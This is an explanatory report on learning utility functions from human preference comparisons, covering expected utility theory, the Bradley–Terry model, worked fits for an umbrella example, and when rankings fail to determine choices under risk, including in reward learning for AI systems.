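# Learning utility functions from few human preference judgements, and when a ranking is enough to decide

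## Utility functions, rankings and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, decision theorists use them to work out what a consistent person would choose when results are uncertain, and engineers who train AI systems fit very similar functions to human judgements. People don't have these numbers in mind, so someone has to infer them from answers to questions, usually simple ones such as whether the person prefers A or B.

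How much we can learn from preference judgements depends on what the utility numbers need to represent. A utility function is ordinal if its numbers represent only the order of the outcomes. It is cardinal if the ratios of differences between the numbers are also meaningful, so that one improvement can be worth five times as much as another. Someone choosing the best of several certain outcomes needs only the order. When the outcomes are uncertain, the order may not be enough, as when someone is deciding about a walk and it might rain.

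### A walk with or without an umbrella

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone going for a walk must decide whether to take an umbrella. The best outcome is a dry walk with free hands, and the worst is a soaking. A walk with the umbrella falls in between and, for simplicity, is equally pleasant in either weather. The best outcome has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and the middle one has utility u, between 0 and 1. The chance of rain is r.

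| | Dry (chance 1 − r) | Rain (chance r) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 1 | 0 |
| Take the umbrella | u | u |

Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery, meaning an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, which here is (1 − r) × 1 + r × 0 = 1 − r. Taking the umbrella has utility u whatever the weather. A person who maximises expected utility therefore takes it when u is greater than 1 − r. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, u has to exceed 0.7.

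The forecast gives r, but the ranking only places u between 0 and 1, which is not enough to determine what this person should do. Three outcomes, with utilities 1, u and 0, are the smallest case in which a ranking can be insufficient, and this report uses them as its example from here on. The calculation assumed that numbers can represent preferences and that averaging those numbers makes sense.

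### What a ranking fixes

Numbers can reproduce a person's preferences only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. For a finite set of outcomes, these two conditions are enough, because the outcomes can be ordered from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and each outcome's place can serve as its number.

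The usual defence of transitivity is that circular preferences cost money. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B and B for C, then pay a little to get A back. They end up with what they started with, minus the payment, and could repeat the cycle. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ranking two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality does not require people to rank every such pair. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill in the missing rankings without breaking any of the other rules.

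With infinitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity are no longer enough. The economist Gerard Debreu supplied conditions that are, in a paper of 1954. Roughly, if preferences are also continuous, so that a small enough change to an outcome never overturns a strict preference, and if the set of outcomes is reasonably well behaved (bundles of goods in varying quantities will do), then a utility function exists. Suppes (1955), reviewing the volume that contained the paper, pointed to an ordering that has none. It is the lexicographic ordering of points in the plane, in which the first coordinate decides and the second only breaks ties. A person with such preferences would take any gain in the first good, however slight, over any amount of the second. Each value of the first coordinate would then need a stretch of the number line to itself, to hold all the tie-breaks, and the line does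 not have room for that many separate stretches. (Every stretch contains a fraction, and the values of the first coordinate outnumber the fractions.)

When Debreu's utility function exists, it is not unique. Any strictly increasing transformation of it, such as doubling the numbers, cubing them or stretching the top of the scale, represents the ranking equally well. In the umbrella case, (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) are therefore equivalent as ordinal utility functions.

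Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless because they depend on which numbers are chosen to represent the ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one lottery gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. If the top outcome is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second lottery looks better.

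### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

To make averaging legitimate, the numbers have to come from somewhere richer than a ranking of sure outcomes. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, found the extra structure in preferences between lotteries. Their theorem, from the 1940s, rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person ranks one at least as high as the other.
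- Transitivity: if lottery M is at least as good as L, and N at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B and otherwise C is at least as good as the same chance p of A and otherwise C, whatever C may be.

The theorem states that a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function on the outcomes represents them by expected utility: the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average. (It also assumes that people treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.)

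Suppose there are three outcomes. By continuity, the person finds some lottery between the best and worst outcomes exactly as good as the middle one. Call that lottery's chance of the best outcome u. By independence, replacing the middle outcome with this lottery wherever it appears makes no difference to the person. Take any lottery with chance a of the best outcome, b of the middle and c of the worst. After the replacement, it contains only the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best is a + b × u. The person prefers whichever of two such lotteries has the higher chance of the best outcome, so a + b × u ranks every lottery. This is the expected utility when the outcomes have utilities 1, u and 0. The axioms therefore imply that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, without assuming that people compute averages.

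Both new axioms have critics. Continuity seems to require accepting some tiny risk of death for $10, which many people say they would refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The objection to independence is stronger, because many people's actual choices break it, most famously in the Allais paradox, and many of them do not feel irrational when this is pointed out. A single number u does not summarise how those people choose under risk, however carefully it is measured.

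### One unknown number

The utilities in the theorem are not unique, but they are much more constrained than Debreu's. They can all be multiplied by the same positive number and increased or decreased by the same constant, which the textbook *Game Theory* (2013) calls a positive affine transformation. This changes no choice, because the same transformation applies to every lottery's expected utility and so keeps the lotteries in the same order. It also preserves the ratios between differences in utility, and in this sense the utilities are cardinal.

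The encyclopedia's example uses three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. Suppose a person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. On both scales, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

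So two of the numbers are free choices, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 uses up both choices. With n outcomes that leaves n − 2 numbers to find, and with three outcomes it leaves one, u. This is the probability of the best outcome at which the person is indifferent between the middle outcome and a lottery over the best and worst. *Utilities*, a teaching text, describes the search for u with a lottery of 100 tickets, some of which win the best outcome and the rest the worst. The questioner adds winning tickets if the person prefers the middle outcome and removes some if they prefer the lottery. If the person is indifferent at 75 winning tickets, u is 0.75. A walker with that utility takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25 per cent.

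Every question in that search is a comparison, and the answers can determine u because one of the options is a lottery. Comparisons between sure outcomes reveal only the ranking, even when every pair is compared without error.

The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* states that u is a cardinal measure only with respect to lotteries. A cautious person might prefer the middle outcome to a 90 per cent chance of the best one, which puts u for the middle outcome above 0.9, and still say that they would enjoy it about halfway between the worst and the best. A value above 0.9 is the right one for predicting that person's risky choices or advising on them, but it may be quite wrong as a measure of how much they like the outcome.

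The utility function u also does not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may both be indifferent at 3/4 even though one thinks of the scale as running from torment to bliss and the other from bad to slightly less bad. Adding their utilities requires a further assumption about how the two scales line up. Anyone who pools many people's answers into one utility function makes such an assumption, even if they don't state it.

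### Why researchers ask for comparisons

Much research asks people to compare guaranteed outcomes instead of asking for numbers directly. Few people could put a number on *utility* unprompted, but a rating from 1 to 10 is a familiar request. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives the standard reason for preferring comparisons, which is that researchers assume relative judgements are easier to give than absolute scores.

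The assumption has decent support. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people in each. People were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items was larger or better. The team then converted the numbers into comparisons so that both versions could be scored the same way. Direct comparisons were faster and had lower error rates in all seven tasks. For distances between pairs of cities, the error rate was 17 per cent with direct comparisons and 46 per cent with numbers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. The gaps in error rate were smaller in the two tasks closest to preference, which have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between people. The rates were 29 per cent with comparisons and 31 per cent with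 numbers for rating advertising taglines, and 22 and 27 per cent for judging the relevance of search results.

People also use number scales differently. One reviewer's 7 may be another's 5, and *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) treats the distortion as arbitrary and unknown. As long as each reviewer gives higher numbers to better items, the distortion is an increasing transformation. It makes the distances between ratings unreliable but preserves their order, so it does not affect a researcher who uses only the order. A rating also depends on the rater's unspoken standard, whereas in a comparison, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, the standard is explicitly the other item.

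Ratings sometimes work better than comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports that in machine translation, people agreed more when they rated single translations on a five-point scale than when they judged pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.51 for the ratings and 0.39 for the pairs. Comparisons look like a good default, but researchers should check that they suit the task.

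Human answers are scarce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught AI systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. They used the answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores the system's behaviour. To do this, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in utility into probabilities of choice. They left out pairs of clips that people said they were unable to compare, so the data made people's preferences look more complete than they were.

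Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question, and the experiments with real people used between half an hour and five hours of their time. Having a person score all of the system's behaviour directly would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. Still, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, call labelling comparisons a major bottleneck, and the arithmetic supports them. At four seconds a pair, comparing every pair in a set of 100 outcomes (4,950 pairs) would take five and a half hours, and doing the same for 1,000 outcomes (499,500 pairs) would take about 555 hours.

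## Fitting a utility function to comparisons and rankings

People who compare the same two outcomes several times do not always give the same answer, and different people often disagree. Statisticians fitting a utility function to such answers usually account for this with the random utility model. It assumes that each outcome has a true utility, but that each time people answer, they perceive that utility plus some random noise and pick whichever outcome looks better. They therefore pick a far better outcome nearly every time, and each of two almost equal outcomes about half the time. This lets a statistician use how often people pick each outcome to estimate how far apart the utilities are.

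### From noise to probabilities

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution. If the noise on each outcome is independent and has standard deviation σ, the probability that a person prefers A to B is Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 × σ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. The √2 appears because both outcomes contribute noise.

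The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function in place of Φ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In this model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is u(A) − u(B). If we define each outcome's strength as s = e^u, the probability of choosing A over B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), which is easier to calculate by hand. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

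The logistic formula also follows from random noise if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. In 1967, Thompson and Singh proposed a psychological interpretation in which the noise is roughly normal if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, and usually Gumbel if it is the strongest of many stimuli. It would be hard to tell which applies to someone comparing two holidays, but it rarely matters, because Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

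The Bradley–Terry model can also be derived from a rule that odds multiply, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1955. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. The model follows from requiring this of every three outcomes. The rule is a strong assumption, but anyone who has compared all three pairs can check it.

People sometimes rank several outcomes at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, the first from the whole set and each later one from the outcomes that remain. At each stage, the chance of choosing an outcome is its strength divided by the total strength of the outcomes still available. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the chance of the ranking A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38 per cent. Gumbel noise gives exactly this formula, and the lecture slides *preference modeling* list the explicit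 likelihood among the model's advantages. A ranking of three outcomes implies three comparisons, but they are not independent answers because they all come from the same draw of noise.

### A fit with twenty answers

In the umbrella example, call the best outcome A, the middle one B and the worst C. Suppose that A beats B in 7 of 10 answers and B beats C in 8 of 10. The likelihood of a set of utilities is the probability that the model, with those utilities, gives to the answers people actually gave. If p is the chance that A beats B, and q is the chance that B beats C, the likelihood is

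p^7 × (1 − p)^3 × q^8 × (1 − q)^2

The likelihood is highest at p = 0.7 and q = 0.8. The utility gaps are the log-odds, so A is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 above B, and B is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 above C. The model uses only differences, so we can set C's utility to 0, which puts B at 1.39 and A at about 2.23. Dividing by 2.23 gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.62 and 0. Thurstone's model, which assumes normal noise, also puts B at 0.62 on this scale.

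With more outcomes and more pairs there is usually no such shortcut, and a computer has to move towards the highest likelihood in small steps. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) gives the direction of each step. Each comparison contributes its result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the probability of a win under the current utilities, so an outcome's utility rises if it has won more often than predicted and falls if it has won less often. The logarithm of the likelihood is concave, so the steps can't get stuck at a lower peak. The Elo system in chess takes one such step after each game, updating the ratings of the two players involved.

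How far could 0.62 be from the value that unlimited answers would give? Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) units of information about its log-odds, so n comparisons leave a variance of about 1 / (n × p(1 − p)). For the two gaps, the variances are 0.476 and 0.625. The delta method turns them into a variance for B's utility, which is b / (a + b), where a is the gap between A and B and b is the gap between B and C. When a rises slightly, B's utility changes by −b / (a + b)² = −0.278 times as much, and when b rises slightly, it changes by a / (a + b)² = 0.170 times as much. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by its variance and adding gives

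0.278² × 0.476 + 0.170² × 0.625 = 0.055

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.23. Two standard errors either side of 0.62 gives a range from 0.16 to beyond the top of the scale, so twenty answers leave B's position very uncertain. (With so few answers, the delta method is only a rough guide.) Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so reducing this one to 0.05 takes about 22 times as many, or roughly 440 comparisons.

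The standard error covers only chance variation in the answers. Using 0.62 as the u in the umbrella decision also requires assuming that the fitted distances measure strength of preference.

### Numbers, features and functions

The fit above gave each outcome its own number. This is the most flexible choice for a short list because it can represent any utilities. But the answers about A, B and C don't help estimate the utility of a fourth outcome, D, until someone compares D with one of them.

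A weighted sum of features avoids this. Each outcome has measurable features, and the fit estimates one weight for each. In the umbrella case, the features could be getting soaked and having to carry something. A has neither, B involves carrying and C involves a soaking, so the fitted gaps imply that carrying lowers utility by 0.85 and a soaking lowers it by 2.23. A walk with a broken umbrella involves both, so its utility should be 0.85 below C's, although nobody has compared it with anything. This prediction assumes that the two effects add up, but a person who is already soaked may hardly notice the umbrella.

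In robotics, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) uses features of a whole trajectory, such as a car's average speed and its smallest distance from another car. People watch two trajectories and pick one. The method starts with a probability distribution over the possible feature weights and updates it with every answer. This gives a range of plausible weights instead of a single best guess, but the computation becomes impractical with many parameters, so in practice the method is limited to simple formulas.

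Bıyık instead uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which avoids choosing a formula for utility in advance. Bıyık assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar utilities, and that this similarity fades as the features move apart. Each answer then shifts the estimates for nearby trajectories, and the uncertainty stays wide where there have been few questions. Because comparisons reveal only differences, Bıyık sets the utility of one reference point to zero. The exact updated distribution has no convenient form, so Bıyık approximates it with a multidimensional bell curve centred on its peak. According to Truong and colleagues, the computation for each step in finding that peak grows with the cube of the number of distinct points compared. Bıyık also assumes that the number of features is small.

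Neural networks can handle far larger inputs, such as video or text, and large reward models use them. Training maximises the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, with the network's output as the utility. Standard training gives one fitted function with no measure of its uncertainty. This is a serious problem when there are few answers, because a fit to twenty answers would look as precise as a fit to twenty thousand.

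### When the answers leave utilities open

If A beats B in all ten answers, the observed odds are 10 to 0 and their logarithm is infinite, so a larger utility gap between A and B always makes the answers more likely. This happens often in small samples. A person who prefers A nine times in ten will still choose it ten times out of ten with probability 35 per cent. In general, the estimates are finite only if, however we split the outcomes into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. Hamilton and colleagues quote this condition, which L. R. Ford stated in 1957.

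The usual remedy is to penalise large utilities. The fit maximises the log-likelihood minus (λ/2) times the sum of the squared utilities, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Truong and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a prior, a starting belief that each utility comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/λ. If A wins ten comparisons out of ten, λ = 1 gives a gap of 2.1, so A should win 89 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1 the gap is 3.9, and A should win 98 per cent of the time. Both gaps are finite, but we cannot tell from the answers alone which is better, so the researcher's choice of λ matters a good deal. It matters less in the twenty-answer example, where λ = 1 shrinks the gaps from 0.85 and 1.39 to 0.54 and 0.94. Because both gaps shrink by similar proportions, B's place on the 0-to-1 scale only moves from 0.62 to 0.63.

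To put all the outcomes on one scale, we need a chain of comparisons linking every outcome to every other. Suppose people compare walks with walks and meals with meals, but never a walk with a meal. However many answers they give, we could add 100 to the utility of every meal without changing the probability of any answer. A prior would still put walks and meals on one scale by centring both groups on zero, but the claim that an average walk is as good as an average meal would then come entirely from the prior.

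A single weak link between two groups of items puts them on the same scale, but leaves a large error in the distance between them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure how well a set of comparisons covers the differences that matter for the intended use, which they call its connectivity. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, then tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, which contains general requests to a chatbot. Two safety datasets had low connectivity to the test and produced accuracies of 74 and 75 per cent. A third dataset, SHP, had much higher connectivity and reached 78 per cent, even though it produced smaller utility gaps. UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82 per cent. These results come from only four datasets, and accuracy here means agreement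 with another reward model, which supplied the test labels.

In chatbot training, people typically compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of these comparisons, so the data cannot determine a separate constant for each prompt. If a poem scores 3 for one prompt and a piece of tax advice scores 1 for another, people do not necessarily like the poem more.

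### Answers that no utility function fits

The twenty answers included no comparison of A with C. Multiplying the odds gives 28 to 3, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 90 per cent of the time. If ten people then compared A with C and A won only seven times, no Bradley–Terry utilities could match all three results exactly, and the best fit would be a compromise between them.

| Comparison | Observed | Best fit |
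|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 61% |
| B beats C | 80% | 71% |
| A beats C | 70% | 79% |

B moves from 0.62 to 0.67. The remaining errors form a small circular preference that the utility function cannot represent. A does 9 points better against B than the fit predicts, B does 9 points better against C, and C does 9 points better against A.

The Hodge decomposition, a technique from geometry, separates these parts in general. It starts with a number for each compared pair, such as the log-odds. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) splits any such data into three components: a global ranking, which a utility function can represent; cycles among three outcomes, like the one above; and longer cycles that we can't break into threes because the necessary pairs weren't compared. The method is fast because it finds the components by least squares, and the size of the cyclic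 components shows how much of the data a utility function leaves out.

If someone's answers are purely circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A by equal amounts, the decomposition gives all three outcomes the same utility. Another approach is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. Here that ranking would keep two of the three preferences and reverse the third, but the data give no basis for choosing which to reverse. This approach is also much harder to compute, because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Equal utilities seem to represent a symmetrical cycle more faithfully, though they discard all three preferences the person expressed.

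In a toy experiment, a small neural network learned utilities for the items of an ordered list, using only comparisons between them and the Bradley–Terry likelihood. With perfect answers, the utilities rose by about the same amount from each item to the next. This even spacing must have come from the training procedure, since error-free comparisons contain only an order. With 10 per cent of the answers random, the network still recovered the right order. When the comparisons among some of the items formed a cycle, it gave those items similar utilities and recovered a reasonable approximation elsewhere. These results are encouraging for random mistakes, which are close to what the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but are weaker evidence about people whose mistakes follow a pattern.

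The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 1* give an example, from a 1994 paper by Mellers and Biagini, of choices that don't fit any single set of utilities with equal, independent noise. Laptop X weighs 1.03 kg and costs $1,000, Y weighs 1.02 kg and costs $1,100, and Z weighs 0.45 kg and costs $2,000. People preferred X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, so there was no cycle, but they chose X over Y more consistently than X over Z. Under such a model, X's utility would be further above Z's than above Y's, so people would choose X over Z more consistently. A likely reason for the mismatch is that X and Y weigh almost the same, which makes the cheaper one an easy choice, whereas choosing between X and Z means trading weight against price. A more general version of Thurstone's model, in which the noise on similar options is correlated, can fit these choices.

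Pooling people's answers can also create cycles that no individual has. Suppose a third of people rank the outcomes A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These comparisons look the same as those from a single group whose members answer inconsistently, and the fit gives all three outcomes equal utility. Full rankings would reveal the three groups, which is why Bıyık uses rankings to fit several utility functions at once. Ragain and Ugander (2018) describe popular ranking models as often too rigid for human data, which can combine several clusters of opinion with intransitive and incomplete rankings.

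### What a fit recovers when Bradley–Terry is false

We can fit Bradley–Terry utilities to any of these datasets, whether or not the model is true. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, averaged over the pairs that people compared. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another and is zero when they agree. Given enough data, the fit recovers the correct probabilities if the Bradley–Terry model is true; otherwise, the result depends on how often each pair appears.

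For the three outcomes, B's fitted utility depends on how often each pair is compared, even when people's preferences stay the same. In this example, A's win rate stays at 70 per cent against both B and C, and B's stays at 80 per cent against C. B's utility is 0.62 if A and C are never compared, 0.67 if all three pairs are compared equally often, and 0.73 if A and C are compared ten times as often as each other pair. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not remove the difference.

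Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on artificial data with 16 items. They altered the choice probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry model could match them, without changing which Bradley–Terry model was closest. They then fitted both the original and the altered data. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted utilities were close to the same target, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original data and 0.07 for the altered data on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. Stable utility estimates are therefore not evidence that the model is right, and a researcher has to check its predictions against the observed win rates.

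The paper also shows that Bradley–Terry holds exactly when the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt come independently from two separate sources. An answer's utility is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the preferred answers and its frequency among the rejected ones. The condition fails if someone makes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, so it can't justify using the model on datasets built that way. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that testing for the condition may be difficult with data as complicated as text.

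### Preferences with gaps

Each comparison so far has had an answer, even if the answers were inconsistent, but someone with incomplete preferences may have no answer to give. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps.

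A questionnaire that forces a choice can hide a preferential gap. If the person picks at random, each country wins half the time, and the fit gives them equal utility. If they were equal, a small pay rise in the second country should make it the better option. Someone with a preferential gap will usually still be unable to choose, so the model wrongly predicts a shift towards the second country. Allowing people to answer "equal" does not solve the problem either. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no ties, and *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists extensions that add them, but a tie still means that the two options have the same utility.

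Tan and colleagues suggest representations that allow for outcomes a person cannot compare. One gives each outcome an interval instead of a number, and a person prefers one outcome to another only when the intervals do not overlap. Another keeps a separate number for each value, such as freedom and security, and does not always combine them into a total. They concede that utility functions are useful largely because they are compact, and that a bare list of comparisons would give little guidance in a new situation. A single number may be good enough where people are willing to trade their values against one another, as they do when choosing a laptop. Overlapping intervals would leave the emigrant's decision open, whereas a utility function fitted to coin tosses would recommend whichever country happened to win more of them.

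## Why the same ranking can support opposite choices under risk

Ruth and Jim rank the three outcomes of the umbrella decision in the same order, but the middle one, a walk with the umbrella, has utility 0.9 for Ruth and 0.2 for Jim. If the chance of rain is 50 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home gives an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, which has expected utility 0.5 for both of them. Ruth should take the umbrella, because 0.9 is more than 0.5, and Jim should leave it, because 0.2 is less. They should make opposite choices whenever the chance of rain is between 10 and 80 per cent.

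Yet Ruth and Jim would give the same answer to every question about which of two outcomes they prefer. An adviser who knows only those answers has no reason to advise them differently, but the same advice will be wrong for one of them. If both take the umbrella, Jim loses 0.3, and if both leave it, Ruth loses 0.4.

### Which changes of scale preserve choices

Even unlimited comparisons of sure outcomes would identify only the order of the outcomes, so any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function u fits them equally well. Unlimited comparisons of lotteries would rule out all of these except the positive affine transformations, v = a × u + b with a greater than 0, because only those preserve every choice between lotteries.

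Suppose that v ranks every lottery as u does. Take any outcome X, and let q be its utility under u once we have set the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. Under u, X is exactly as good as a lottery with chance q of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Since v ranks lotteries in the same way, it must also make these two options equal:

v(X) = q × v(best) + (1 − q) × v(worst) = (v(best) − v(worst)) × q + v(worst)

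X could be any outcome, so v is q multiplied by one positive number, plus a constant. Since q is a positive affine transformation of u, so is v.

Cubing, for example, turns Ruth's 0.9 into 0.729, which switches her choice from the middle outcome to an 80 per cent chance of the best one. In general, two values of u lead to opposite choices between the middle outcome and any lottery over the best and worst outcomes whose chance of the best falls between those values.

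The same ambiguity affects how we judge a long run of choices. Suppose that dry and wet days alternate and that someone always takes the umbrella. Their regret is the utility they lose compared with the best fixed habit. Over T days, where T is even, always taking the umbrella earns u × T and always leaving it earns T/2. If u is 0.9, the regret is zero. If u is 0.2, the regret is 0.3 × T.

Barakat (2026), in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, proves a similar result for games, where the opponents' moves take the place of the weather. Players can give identical answers to every comparison in two games, but the same sequence of play can have zero regret in one game and steadily growing regret in the other. A player's best reply to a known move depends only on the player's ranking, so it is the same in both games. The pure Nash equilibria, in which every player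 makes a best reply to the others, are therefore also the same.

### Rewards for sequences of actions

Engineers who train robots and game-playing systems often learn a reward function that scores each move, which is a step from one state to another through an action. The return of a trajectory, or sequence of moves, is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how far a reward function could change without changing the data it is learned from, even if that data were unlimited.

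| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | Multiplying all rewards by one positive number; shaping that shifts every return by the same constant; any change to moves that can never occur |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | All of those above, and possibly others |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of trajectories | In every environment, multiplying by one positive number and changing impossible moves; in some environments, any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero |
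| Noisy comparisons of fragments that follow the Bradley–Terry model | Only changes to impossible moves |

Shaping gives every state a number, then adds to each move's reward the discounted number of the next state minus the number of the current state. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for the starting state's number. If all possible starting states have the same number, every return shifts by the same constant. Rescaling the rewards by a positive number multiplies every return by that number. The result for lotteries is therefore the von Neumann–Morgenstern result, with returns as the utilities.

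Noiseless comparisons of fragments are informative in some environments because returns are sums. If the worst day is worth 0, a middle day u and the best day 1, then someone who compares two middle days with one best and one worst day is comparing 2u with 1, ignoring the discount. Their answer shows whether u is above 0.5. This works only if the person judges a sequence by adding up its parts, and if the comparisons include sequences that trade those parts off against each other.

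The umbrella decision offers no such opportunity because it ends after one move. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit the comparisons as well as rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, but the two sets lead to opposite actions when the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they studied leave some ambiguity but are still enough to compute the best way to act in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Noisy comparisons do better because, under the Bradley–Terry model, how often each option is chosen depends on the size of the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues warn, however, that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

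### One developer and two prompts

A chatbot's developer doesn't know what users will ask. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, study whether comparisons of responses are enough to choose between whole language models. They treat a model as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and they assume that the developer's preferences between models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Each data point is a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the developer prefers. They allow any number of labels and assume that all of them are correct.

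A training algorithm receives the labels and a set of feasible models, those that training could produce, and returns one of them. According to Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem 4.1, no algorithm returns the most preferred feasible model for every set of models and every preference.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such an algorithm exists and has just two feasible models to choose from, which respond differently to only two prompts. Model 1 has the better answer to a question about drug doses, and Model 2 has the better answer to a request for a wedding toast. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case but give the prompts different weights. With made-up numbers, one developer values the better medical answer at 5 and the better toast at 1, and therefore prefers Model 1. The other developer has these values reversed and prefers Model 2.

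Both developers would label every pair of responses identically. The algorithm would therefore receive the same data from both and return the same model, which would be wrong for one of them. An algorithm that tossed a coin would give each developer the wrong model half the time.

More labels would not help, since the two developers' labels agree however many there are. Nor does the difficulty come from averaging over people who disagree, because each developer has consistent preferences. The proof even allows the developers to agree about every lottery between responses to the same prompt. From such lotteries, we could learn how much better one medical answer is than another, relative to a third, but not how many good toasts a good medical answer is worth. The same problem arises when comparing Ruth's utilities with Jim's.

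The theorem depends on a trade-off. If training could produce a model with both the better medical answer and the better toast, both developers would want that model, and the labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They tracked 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent had a higher loss than at the start. This suggests that training improves the model's handling of some prompts at the expense of others, though the evidence is indirect because a higher loss on a comparison does not necessarily mean a worse answer.

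### Prompts as chance events

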